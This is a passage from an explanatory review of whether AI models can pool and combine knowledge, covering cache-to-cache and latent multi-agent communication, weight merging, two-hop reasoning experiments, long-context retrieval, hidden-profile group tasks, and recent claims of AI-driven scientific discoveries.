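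Each layer also stores two lists for every token, a key and a value. When the model comes to a later token, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens matter and takes information from their values. Together, the stored keys and values are called the KV cache, which works like a set of notes on everything the model has read so far. *Beyond tokens* (2026) ranks the things models can send each other by how much information they carry, placing the cache above hidden states and hidden states above the lists that stand for individual tokens. Another drawback of hidden states is that the receiving model needs a similar design.

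#### Cache-to-Cache

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connected models from different families. Their method works as follows:

1. Both models read the same question, and each builds its own cache.
2. A small additional network, the fuser, converts the first model's cache into the second's format and combines the two.
3. A gate at each layer determines whether the result goes into the second model's cache.
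4. The second model writes its answer using the altered cache.

Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 general examples and left both models unchanged. In the main tests, the receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba. They paired it with three senders on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Passing the cache instead of a written analysis raised average accuracy by 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the sender, and Fu and colleagues report an average speedup of 2.5 times. In one test, the text exchange took 1.6 seconds, mostly because the sender had to write 80 tokens one by one, while the cache exchange took under half a second.

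A set of control experiments shows where the accuracy came from. These are averages over the four tests, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the different model:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after extra training | 41.5% |
| Receiver with a written analysis from a different model | 42.6% |
| Receiver joined by a fuser to a second copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Receiver joined by a fuser to a different model | 48.0% |

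The fuser raised accuracy by 11 points, but only about 1.5 points depended on the sender being a different model from the receiver. The rest appeared even when the sender had no knowledge the receiver lacked. The sender was a weak model, so a more knowledgeable one might have contributed more. Fu and colleagues found that gains generally grew with the sender's size. The comparison with text is also uneven because the fuser was trained and the text exchange was not.

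A poor sender can mislead the receiver through either its written analysis or its cache. When Fu and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, the written analysis lowered the new receiver's score on one test from 38.4% to 32.1%, but the cache raised it to 43.5%.

Connecting many models this way would take a lot of training. Ten models make 90 ordered pairs of sender and receiver, and each pair might need its own fuser. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes to avoid this training by calculating the conversion directly. The method rotates the sender's hidden states to fit the receiver's inputs, as one might turn a map to line up with another, and places the result at the start of the receiver's text.

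#### LatentMAS

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which models exchange almost no text. In one version, four copies of a model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, usually for 40 to 80 steps, then passes its whole cache to the critic, which continues from it. Only the solver produces text. The method needs no training, only a simple conversion that makes hidden states resemble ordinary inputs.

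Across nine tests, LatentMAS was on average 2.8% more accurate than the same four roles exchanging text, and about four times as fast. In a second version, where "experts" in mathematics, science and coding reported to a summariser, the gain in accuracy was 4.6%. The paper also reports a larger gain of 14.6% over a single model working alone, which text-based teams also beat easily. On medical examination questions, for example, the largest model scored 64.7% alone, 80.7% with LatentMAS and 80.3% with a text-based team.

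So the main benefit here was speed. The experts were copies of the same model with different instructions, so LatentMAS could not pool knowledge that separate models had learned. It passes one copy's work on the current question to another copy, whose weights do not change.

#### Whether the receiver uses the message

Zou and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions, one step of a model's hidden states can express as much as several hundred tokens. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested how much of that information the receiving model uses. They ran LatentMAS on two sizes of model but sometimes replaced the message with one the sender had produced for a different question. If the content mattered, the wrong message should have removed the benefit.

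| Test and model size | Effect of the right message | Effect of a message about another question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, 4 billion weights | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Competition maths, 8 billion weights | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| School maths, 4 billion weights | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| School maths, 8 billion weights | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

The figures are differences in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no message. On competition problems, more than half of the benefit remained when the message was about the wrong problem, and for the larger model nearly all of it did. It is not clear why an irrelevant message would help. Each result is based on 40 to 100 questions, and for the larger model the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. Even so, an improvement in accuracy alone does not show that one model has learned something from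 another.

Zhang and Emu also cite work in which compressed caches did as well as or better than full ones on several tests, so sending more numbers does not reliably communicate more.

### What a trillion bits contain

The same doubt applies to Hinton's trillions of bits, which measure the size of an update rather than how much knowledge it contains. Wang and colleagues trained one of their biology specialists on 20,000 worked solutions, starting from a model with 72 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, a full list of changes takes up about 1.15 trillion bits. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each solution would have to be about 58 million characters long to supply that much.

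There is a general rule behind this, known as the data processing inequality. For a given base model,

I(world; update) ≤ I(world; data)

where I is the number of bits that one thing gives about another. Training calculates the update from the old weights and the data, and no calculation can add information about the world that was not in what it started from. Random choices made during training do add bits to the update, but those bits only describe the random choices.

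Merging experiments suggest that much of an update is redundant and can be discarded. Wang and colleagues used a method called DARE to keep a randomly chosen fifth of each specialist's changes. With enough specialists, the merged models were about as good as those made by other methods. Crisostomi shows that the changes also have a simple structure. For example, the weights of one layer might form a table with 4,096 rows and columns, or about 17 million numbers. If the changes to that table follow only 16 independent patterns, two narrow tables with a total of about 131,000 numbers can reproduce them.

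Hinton is therefore comparing two different quantities. His 10 bits a second for people leaves out redundancy, while his trillions for machines include it. A fairer comparison would use the program that processes text a thousand times as fast as a person reads, which takes in about 24,000 bits a second. A thousand copies reading different texts and averaging their updates would together take in up to 24 million bits a second, which is far below a trillion but still a million times the rate of one human reader.

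#### The computation that copying saves

A copy could instead send the text it had read. A thousand scientific papers take up about 290 million bits as plain text, roughly 1/4,000 the size of the biology update. But the receiving copy would then have to train on the papers itself, whereas an update delivers the result of that training.

Sharing saves more computation as the number of copies grows. If a thousand copies each process a thousandth of a library and average their updates, they all end up with weights that reflect the whole library. Without sharing, each copy would have to process the whole library itself, which would take a thousand times as much computation in total.

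Counting bits also leaves out the value of working things out. The rules of Go fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position. A perfect strategy would therefore add no information to the rules, but a beginner would still gain from receiving one, because nobody could work it out from the rules alone. Similarly, a copy of AlphaGo's weights plays as well as the original without repeating any of its simulated games. This is the better argument for Hinton's side, and it doesn't depend on models sharing trillions of bits.

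### Learning without forgetting

The argument is simplest for copies that train together and then stop learning. AI systems that kept learning on the job would each risk catastrophic forgetting. In the merging example, the chemistry specialist's third weight is 2.6. If developers then train that specialist on law, the weight may fall to 1.5, because nothing in the legal texts keeps it at 2.6, and the model gets worse at chemistry. Merging involves the same conflict but sets the weight between the two values, whereas further training favours the most recent subject.

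Developers can mix old material with the new if they still have it and can afford to process it again. They can also accept only part of each change. He et al. found that adjusting λ and discarding some of the changes helped merged models keep their base model's general knowledge. Merged models often kept more of this knowledge than models trained on all the skills together, though the jointly trained models were better at the skills themselves.

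Crisostomi warns that a specialist that is good at its task will not necessarily merge well. His explanation of merging also suggests that copies should share their changes early and often, since adding two sets of changes is closest to joint training when neither copy has moved far. A company running a thousand copies might therefore average their changes every night instead of once a year. But each copy would then receive mostly changes from jobs it never does, and keep only a thousandth of what it had learned that day about its own job.

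He and colleagues trained their specialists separately from one base and merged them once, as did Wang and colleagues. Neither group tested a system that learns continuously. Such a system would need hundreds of merges, and small losses could build up. If each merge removed 1% of what remained of an old skill, only about 37% of the skill would be left after a hundred merges.

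## Whether a model that has read two fields connects them

Merging a chemistry model with a law model, or training one model on both subjects, only pools the knowledge. Researchers test whether a model also combines that knowledge by giving it two facts with a known connection and asking a question that requires both. The results depend heavily on whether the facts are in the model's weights, in its context window, or divided among several models.

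### Facts from separate documents

For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented 693 pairs of linked facts. One training example might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked the model which city Russ's spouse was born in. This is a two-hop question because the model has to get from Russ to Hay, the bridge between the two facts, and then from Hay to Showing. The people and cities were fictional, so no model could have seen the answers before.

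Balesni and colleagues trained four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on 30 wordings of each question. For 450 of the pairs, they also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models how such questions work. They used the other 243 pairs for testing.

All four models learned the separate facts. They did well on new two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than guessing when they had to answer immediately.

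Llama 3 could answer some of the questions immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples. A document that mentions Russ and then Showing lets a model learn a direct link between them. But the most interesting connections between fields don't appear in any document, as was the case for fish oil and Raynaud's disease before Swanson linked them.

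In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 facts that linked fictional people to real things. For example, they taught it that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model correctly answered over 99% of questions about the new facts and about 65% of questions about the real ones. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have correctly answered about 64% of the questions that required both. Without writing out its reasoning, it answered about 20% correctly. So the model could sometimes combine facts it had learned separately, but not reliably.

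Models had more success in an experiment where the hints about one thing were spread across many documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes training GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no document said so, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. After training, the model could often answer questions about which country City 50337 was in or what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning steps. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks given to both. Both were unreliable on more complicated problems, and GPT-3.5 never worked out some of the mathematical functions from the examples it saw.

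These experiments differ in whether making the connection helps the model predict its training data. In the unknown-city experiment, treating City 50337 as Paris makes every distance easier to predict, so thousands of small changes to the weights reinforce that link. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, knowing where Hay was born doesn't help the model predict whom Russ married. The unknown-city result supports Hinton's view that compression during training builds connections into the model. But a model could learn to predict papers on fish oil and papers on Raynaud's disease very well without linking the two.

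Training can also teach a model false connections. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five models and found that the same mechanism produces both valid inferences and invented ones. Suppose the training text mentions several people who live in France and speak French, and several who live in Peru and play chess. If the model then learns that someone new lives in France, it may correctly infer that she speaks French, but it may also infer, without good reason, that someone new who lives in Peru plays chess.

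### Why the facts do not combine

To give the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately, a model has to get from Russ to Hay in its earlier layers and from Hay to Showing in its later ones. If Hay's birthplace is stored only in the earlier layers, the model may reach "Hay" too late to look up the birthplace.

Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training the earlier layers of Llama 3 on the marriages and the later layers on the birthplaces. The model still failed. They then suggested another explanation, that training on "Russ is married to" teaches a model to produce the word "Hay". The hidden state that makes a model write a name may differ from the one it has after reading that name, and the model may need the one from reading to look up Hay's birthplace.

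Later work supports a mismatch of this kind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on made-up facts. It learned to answer new two-hop questions immediately, but only if the fact needed for the last step had already been used as the last step of another two-hop question during training. When the model learned a birthplace as a separate fact, its lower layers found the city and its upper layers only turned the result into a word. When a question asks for the birthplace of someone's spouse, the lower layers find the spouse, so the upper layers would have to look up the birthplace, which they have never learned to do.

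Zhang and colleagues got around this by running the question through the same layers twice, so that the layers that had learned the birthplace could use the spouse's name on the second pass. Many controlled studies train a model to predict only the answer, but ordinary language models train on every token, so that solution may not work for them. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a looped model trained on every token answered almost no questions whose bridge was missing from the two-hop training examples. They designed a new kind of looped model, and two of its three versions were almost perfect when trained only on answers. When they trained the new design on every token, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

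#### Repairing the bridge

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied the mismatch in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Shi trained each model on new facts that contradicted its earlier training, for example, that a person was now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new facts 97–100% of the time. But when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they often named the leader of the person's previous country or just answered "Japan".

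Shi then replaced the hidden state at the end of the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" with the one the original model has after reading "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5-7B, this single replacement raised accuracy to about 54%, from 21–28% depending on how the model had learned the fact. So the model could take the second step, but it had often failed because the description of the country did not produce the same hidden state as the country's name.

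Shi's remedy adds a term to the training loss:

extra loss = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the hidden state after the description, and e is the original model's hidden state after reading the name. The extra loss is zero when the two match. Shi adds a similar term to keep descriptions of other people's countries unchanged. This is how the models did on 213 two-hop questions without written steps:

| Model | Facts from original training | New fact, ordinary training | New fact, Shi's method |
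|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |

Extra practice on reasoning examples made almost no difference, with scores of 27–34%. Shi's method did much better, but it made the model less accurate on other facts. After training with this method, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 66% of the similar facts about other people that it had got right before. That is a large loss for learning one new fact, though smaller than with ordinary training, which left the model at 42%.

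The method also requires someone to specify how the new fact relates to its subject, so that the model can practise the right descriptions. This is easy for citizenship but harder for a chemistry finding that might matter to physicians in a way nobody has thought of.

These results are also relevant to weight sharing. After an update from one copy of a model, another copy might be able to state a fact but not use it in an inference.

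### Written steps and recall

Writing out the intermediate step avoids the mismatch. Once the model has written "Hay", the name passes through all the layers, and the model can look up the birthplace as usual. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer therefore have much less trouble with two-hop questions. Written text may not be essential, though. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that models trained to reason through intermediate internal states were nearly as accurate on two-hop questions as models that wrote out the steps.

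The model still has to recall both facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original text that led up to it. They counted it as recalled only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

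GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly. Newer models are therefore much better at storing facts, but they still have trouble recalling them.

Failures of recall matter more when a conclusion needs several facts. Suppose a model recalls 70% of the relevant facts, and its failures are independent. It will recall both facts in a pair 49% of the time. If the model can recover half of the missing facts by reasoning in writing, it will recall 85% of single facts and 72% of pairs.

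Calderon and colleagues found that in the best models, storage was only a few percentage points worse for obscure facts than for popular ones, but recall was often more than 25 points worse. Overlooked connections are likely to depend on obscure facts, because many people would already have thought about the popular ones.

The direction of a question also matters. A model that has read that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club may be able to say where Oasis first played, but not which band first played there. A model might also list the effects of fish oil but fail to mention fish oil when a physician asks what makes platelets less sticky. Models did not have this difficulty with multiple-choice questions, where they only had to recognise the right answer. Hinton's question about the compost heap did not pose this difficulty either, because it named both things being compared.

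Reasoning seems to help recall partly by bringing up related facts. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), a model that first writes down facts on the same topic is more likely to retrieve the one it needs, much as a person might remember someone's name by thinking about where they met. But if the model makes up one of those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models do not search their own knowledge as well as they could. Further training improved this, so some of the remaining failures may be fairly easy to fix.

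None of this shows that a model would make a connection unprompted. The question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" specifies the steps, finding the spouse and then the birthplace, while a physician who asks what might help patients with Raynaud's disease specifies none. Written reasoning lets the model try many possibilities, but as with Gwern's proposed loop, most pairs of facts yield nothing useful.

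### Facts in one context window

Language models can struggle to combine facts even when the facts are in the context window. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gave the birth years of three people and then linked three others to them. For example, given that Anna was born in 1961 and that Ben was born in the same year as Anna, a model might have to give Ben's birth year. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat random guessing. Balesni and colleagues' results with Llama 3 suggest that a model of this size can learn to combine facts in a prompt, but the ability seems to take a lot of training.

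Longer contexts make it harder for a model to find the relevant passage, especially if the passage and the question use different words. A test called NoLiMa hides one sentence in a long stretch of irrelevant text. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence is about Yuki, who lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model must name the character who has been to Dresden. To do this, it has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Connecting two fields often poses the same difficulty, because specialists have different names for similar things.

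*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives results for two small models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a more conventional question-answering test:

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
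| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

At about three-quarters of a word per token, 32,000 tokens is only four papers of 6,000 words. Between the shortest and longest contexts, Qwen2.5-7B lost about a tenth of its accuracy on QA-1 and more than half on NoLiMa. Adjusting how the model tracks each token's position according to the question raised its NoLiMa score to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000. That is a large improvement, but accuracy still fell by almost half between those lengths. The largest models may perform much better on texts this long.

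*UNREAL* (2026) reports that extra passages related to the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages. This is worrying for anyone putting a scientific literature into a model's context window, since most of it will be related to the question. Longer contexts may also lower performance even when a model finds the right passage, according to the title of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025).

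One solution is to give the model only the most relevant passages. In *UNREAL*'s tests on a set of long-context tasks called LOFT, models did better with a selection of passages than with the full text. But someone or something has to select the passages, and a search for Raynaud's disease would have missed the papers on fish oil because nobody had noticed the connection. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) also identifies finding the evidence as the main difficulty. It describes a version of NoLiMa with contexts of up to a million characters, in which some questions depend on two hidden sentences and models must cite the evidence for their answers.

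### Knowledge split among several agents

If one context window can't hold all the material, developers can divide it among several agents, each a copy of a model with its own instructions and context window. The agents then have the same problem as a committee of specialists, whose members do not know what the others know.

Psychologists study this problem with the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. All members of a group receive a shared set of facts that favour a wrong choice. Each member also receives facts that the others lack, but nobody tells them that their information differs. The group can find the right choice only if its members share these facts.

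*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts suggest that the bridge and tunnel are both unsafe, so the group should choose North Hill, which people can still reach by a driveway.

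Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to groups of people and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents. They measured how often individuals chose correctly before discussion, after discussion, and when given all the facts from the start.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at using a complete set of facts but worse at assembling one. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between performance with partial information and performance with full information for people, and about 31% for GPT-4.1. The exact difference is uncertain because there were only three tasks.

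Li and colleagues then created HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks, and tested groups from 15 models. The groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and they kept those that it could usually solve with full information but rarely without it. This may have made the tasks unusually easy for a fully informed model. They did not select tasks because discussion failed on them.

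Newer and more capable models did not always do better in groups. The best groups, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, scored 67.1%, but a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent with all the facts scored 98.1%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did 75 percentage points worse in a group than alone with full information. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning, but the versions tested did not do much better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

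Longer discussions did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three original tasks rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Accuracy was 51.4% in groups of three and 2.3% in groups of seven, although groups of different sizes had different tasks. Adding one agent instructed to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

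#### Sharing or reasoning

The groups might have failed because agents did not share the important facts, or because they could not draw the right conclusion from them. To find out, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in the first round on 18 tasks. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Telling agents to share everything was less effective. With that instruction, GPT-4.1 reached only 46.7% on the three original tasks.

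AI agents have an advantage over people because they can easily send everything in their context windows, so they would not have to recognise which facts were important. Latent communication could have the same benefit if an agent passed on its whole cache. In the evacuation task, though, sharing everything adds only four facts to the seven that everyone already has. If each agent had read a thousand papers, the receiving agent would have to find the relevant sentences in all that text.

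A more selective method also raised accuracy. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts in each of two rounds, along with a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method may work less well for real experts, because an agent with eight facts has a good chance of mentioning the one that matters, but a chemist who knows thousands would need some idea of what her colleagues were missing.

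*Consilience* (2026) describes existing methods for groups of models as only partial solutions. It also warns that agents may settle too early on a persuasive but wrong answer, or make the same mistakes as one another.

### Predicting results in neuroscience

Most of these tests use invented facts or short puzzles. BrainBench instead tests how well models can predict experimental results from real scientific literature. Its creators took abstracts from recent issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each with a different result. Neuroscientists and language models then chose which version they thought was the original. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that the models did better than the experts, and that a model with extra training on neuroscience did better still. Both people and models were more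 likely to be right when they were confident.

The models did not explain their choices. As *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes, the researchers calculated how surprising each version was to the model, using a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

As in the merging experiments, p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. In one example, the original scored 1.459 and the altered version 2.173, so the model chose correctly.

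BrainBench is good evidence that models can draw on a large body of noisy findings. The task partly resembles the experiment on City 50337, in that many earlier papers may point towards the same result. BrainBench doesn't show that models follow a scientific argument as people do. Models trained on text written backwards also did very well, which suggests the test depends at least partly on patterns that don't require normal reading order.

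The test also provides little evidence about work across fields. The questions all concern neuroscience, and some may need knowledge from only one earlier study. Each abstract describes the background and method, so the scientists had already chosen which ideas to combine, and the model only had to predict the result.

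## What literature-reading systems have found across disciplines

BrainBench tests whether models can recognise results that scientists have already obtained. Since 2025, companies and research groups have also asked AI systems for results that nobody has given them. They tend to call every success a discovery, but the word covers three different achievements:

1. Finding a forgotten result means locating an answer that is already in print but that the people who want it have missed.
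2. Joining two known results means drawing a conclusion that needs both of them, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's disease.
3. Producing something new means going beyond what follows from published results, for example with a proof that needs a new idea.

The optimistic argument depends on AI systems combining results from different fields. Fast reading is enough to find a forgotten result, because one document contains the whole answer.

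It is often hard to tell whether a system has combined known results or produced something new. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that even a famous open problem in mathematics may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Experts may need a long time to decide whether a solution contains a significant new idea.

### Answers that were already in print

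The mathematician Paul Erdős left many open questions, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, collects on a website. GPT-5 found papers that already solved problems the website still listed as open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it had not proved anything new.

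This was useful to mathematicians, though it was not what Weil had described. A paper may settle a question in passing, in unfamiliar terms and without mentioning Erdős, so a keyword search can easily miss it. A model may find it by recognising that two differently worded statements mean the same thing. Mathematicians can then check the suggestion by reading the paper, so a wrong one wastes an afternoon, whereas testing a suggestion in medicine can require a clinical trial.

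A problem can stay open for fifty years because it is hard or because nobody has tried it. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI systems have solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the Erdős problems website made them popular. The solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

People also publish partial answers. According to Quanta Magazine, van Doorn, a contributor to the website, worked on Problem 1102 without AI and posted his progress there in November 2025. An AI system that finished such a problem could be building on a person's work, even if no complete solution existed.

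### Drug candidates and bacterial genes

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents, built on Gemini models, that propose hypotheses, criticise and revise them, and rank them in a tournament. This resembles the loop Gwern proposed, except that a scientist sets the question and can give feedback along the way, so the system doesn't have to search through random pairs of facts.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports three tests in biomedicine. In the first, the system proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. In the second, it proposed new targets for treating liver scarring (fibrosis) among the chemical controls that switch genes on and off. In the third, its task was to explain how bacteria pass on certain genes, a process that can spread antibiotic resistance.

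The leukaemia test is the closest to Swanson's work. Papers on a drug describe its effects on cells, and papers on leukaemia describe what the cancer cells need to survive. The system looks for a drug whose effects fit the disease. Researchers then tested some of the proposed drugs and combinations on cells in the laboratory.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) discusses how much researchers can claim from evidence of this kind. If selected drug candidates work on cells, researchers can say that the system, guided by experts, generated candidates with laboratory support. They cannot yet say that the drugs help patients, or how the system would have done without the experts, who may have steered it away from poor ideas.

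#### The gene-transfer result

In the bacterial test, Co-Scientist proposed a mechanism that other scientists had already discovered but not yet published. The test was well designed because the experimenters knew the right answer and the model could not simply have read it.

One objection is that earlier papers already contained much of the answer, even if the conclusion itself was unpublished. If two earlier papers each described part of the mechanism, the system only had to combine the parts. That would still be something Patel said language models never did, but the system would not have worked out the mechanism from scratch.

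The scientists also knew that their question had an interesting answer, and they may have hinted at it in their wording, as Hinton did in his question about the compost heap. To measure how much the wording helped, experimenters could ask the same question of specialists who had read the earlier papers but had not heard about the discovery. If most of them named the same mechanism as Co-Scientist, its success would be little evidence that it can find connections that people miss.

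The bacterial result stayed within one area of biology, so it is evidence that a system can combine published results, but not that it can combine results from distant disciplines.

#### Robin

Robin, from the research group FutureHouse, combines agents that search the literature with an agent called Finch that analyses experimental data. Its developers asked it for new treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages the centre of the retina. *Robin* (2025) describes the result, which follows Swanson's pattern:

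1. Drugs called ROCK inhibitors may help certain cells at the back of the eye to engulf and digest waste.
2. Better removal of waste may protect the retina.
3. Therefore ROCK inhibitors may help people with dry macular degeneration.

Laboratory tests supported the first step. Robin used the results of one round of experiments to choose what to test in the next, and a ROCK inhibitor called ripasudil had the strongest effect of any compound tested. But the experiments used cells, so they did not test whether the drug protects patients' sight. Fish oil, by contrast, had been tested in a small trial with patients.

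Robin's developers describe the link as new, but it was close to earlier proposals. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina, and for related eye diseases. The developers claim only that Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form on the grounds that they affect the removal of waste. An eye specialist who knew about the earlier proposals might have thought of this too. The developers also acknowledge that Finch relied heavily on experts to write its instructions.

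#### Kosmos

Kosmos runs many agents in parallel, some analysing data and others searching the literature. The agents' findings go into a shared record, called a world model, so that one agent can build on what another has found. Readers can trace each claim in the final report to its source. *Kosmos* (2025) reports that the system made discoveries in several scientific fields and that experts in those fields validated them.

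To measure accuracy, the developers gave experts a sample of statements from the system's reports. Each statement described a data analysis, summarised the literature or interpreted the findings. The experts marked each one "supported", "refuted" or "unsure". The developers reviewed every "unsure" answer, and if the statement was unclear or incomplete, they clarified it or added information and asked the expert for a definite verdict.

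Separating the three types of statement makes sense because a system would combine findings from different sources through interpretation, and a single average could hide a weakness there. Suppose a report contains eight correct facts from two fields and two wrong conclusions about how the fields are related. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but it has failed at the part that matters most for work across disciplines.

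Experts judged some statements only after the developers had clarified them, but an ordinary user would see the unclear versions. The method also doesn't measure whether accurate statements are new or important.

#### Learning from measurements instead of papers

All three systems depend on general language models. Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, argues that other scientific AI is still divided by field. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but can't model oceans. Ho wants to train one model on measurements and simulations from many sciences, because much scientific knowledge isn't in the text used to train language models.

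Ho reports some early evidence for this approach. In small and medium-sized tests, a model of fluids did better in aerodynamics or astrophysics after training on data from oceanography or on biological fluids. Researchers can measure such a benefit by comparing two models that use the same amount of computing, one trained on both fields and the other only on the target field. If the first does better in the target field, the other field must have helped. The fields in Ho's example share many physical laws, though, so the result may not carry over to medicine and engineering.

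### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously undescribed biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. Unlike Co-Scientist and Robin, Claude was mainly searching DNA. The Irish Times article *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA, and asked it to find similar ones in databases of billions of gene sequences.

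According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picking out 3,500 enzymes and narrowing these down to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic's biologists then analysed and tested the finding, but nobody knows what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

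According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme. The company claimed credit for noticing the repeating pattern and recognising that the pattern and the enzyme might belong to one system.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. He says he first came across these enzymes in 2022, that he is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them, and that he and his colleagues discovered the neighbouring RNA genes more than a year before the announcement. They had not published their findings, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper with Claude, which he used regularly for his research.

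The dispute is partly about whether the finding was new. Mestre has good evidence that specialists already knew about it. Reporters reviewed messages and figures documenting his work, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer outside his group, told them many people in the field knew about these systems. The Irish Times quotes Anthropic as saying it knew of no earlier publication describing the whole system. Both statements can be true, because scientists often know things for years before publishing them.

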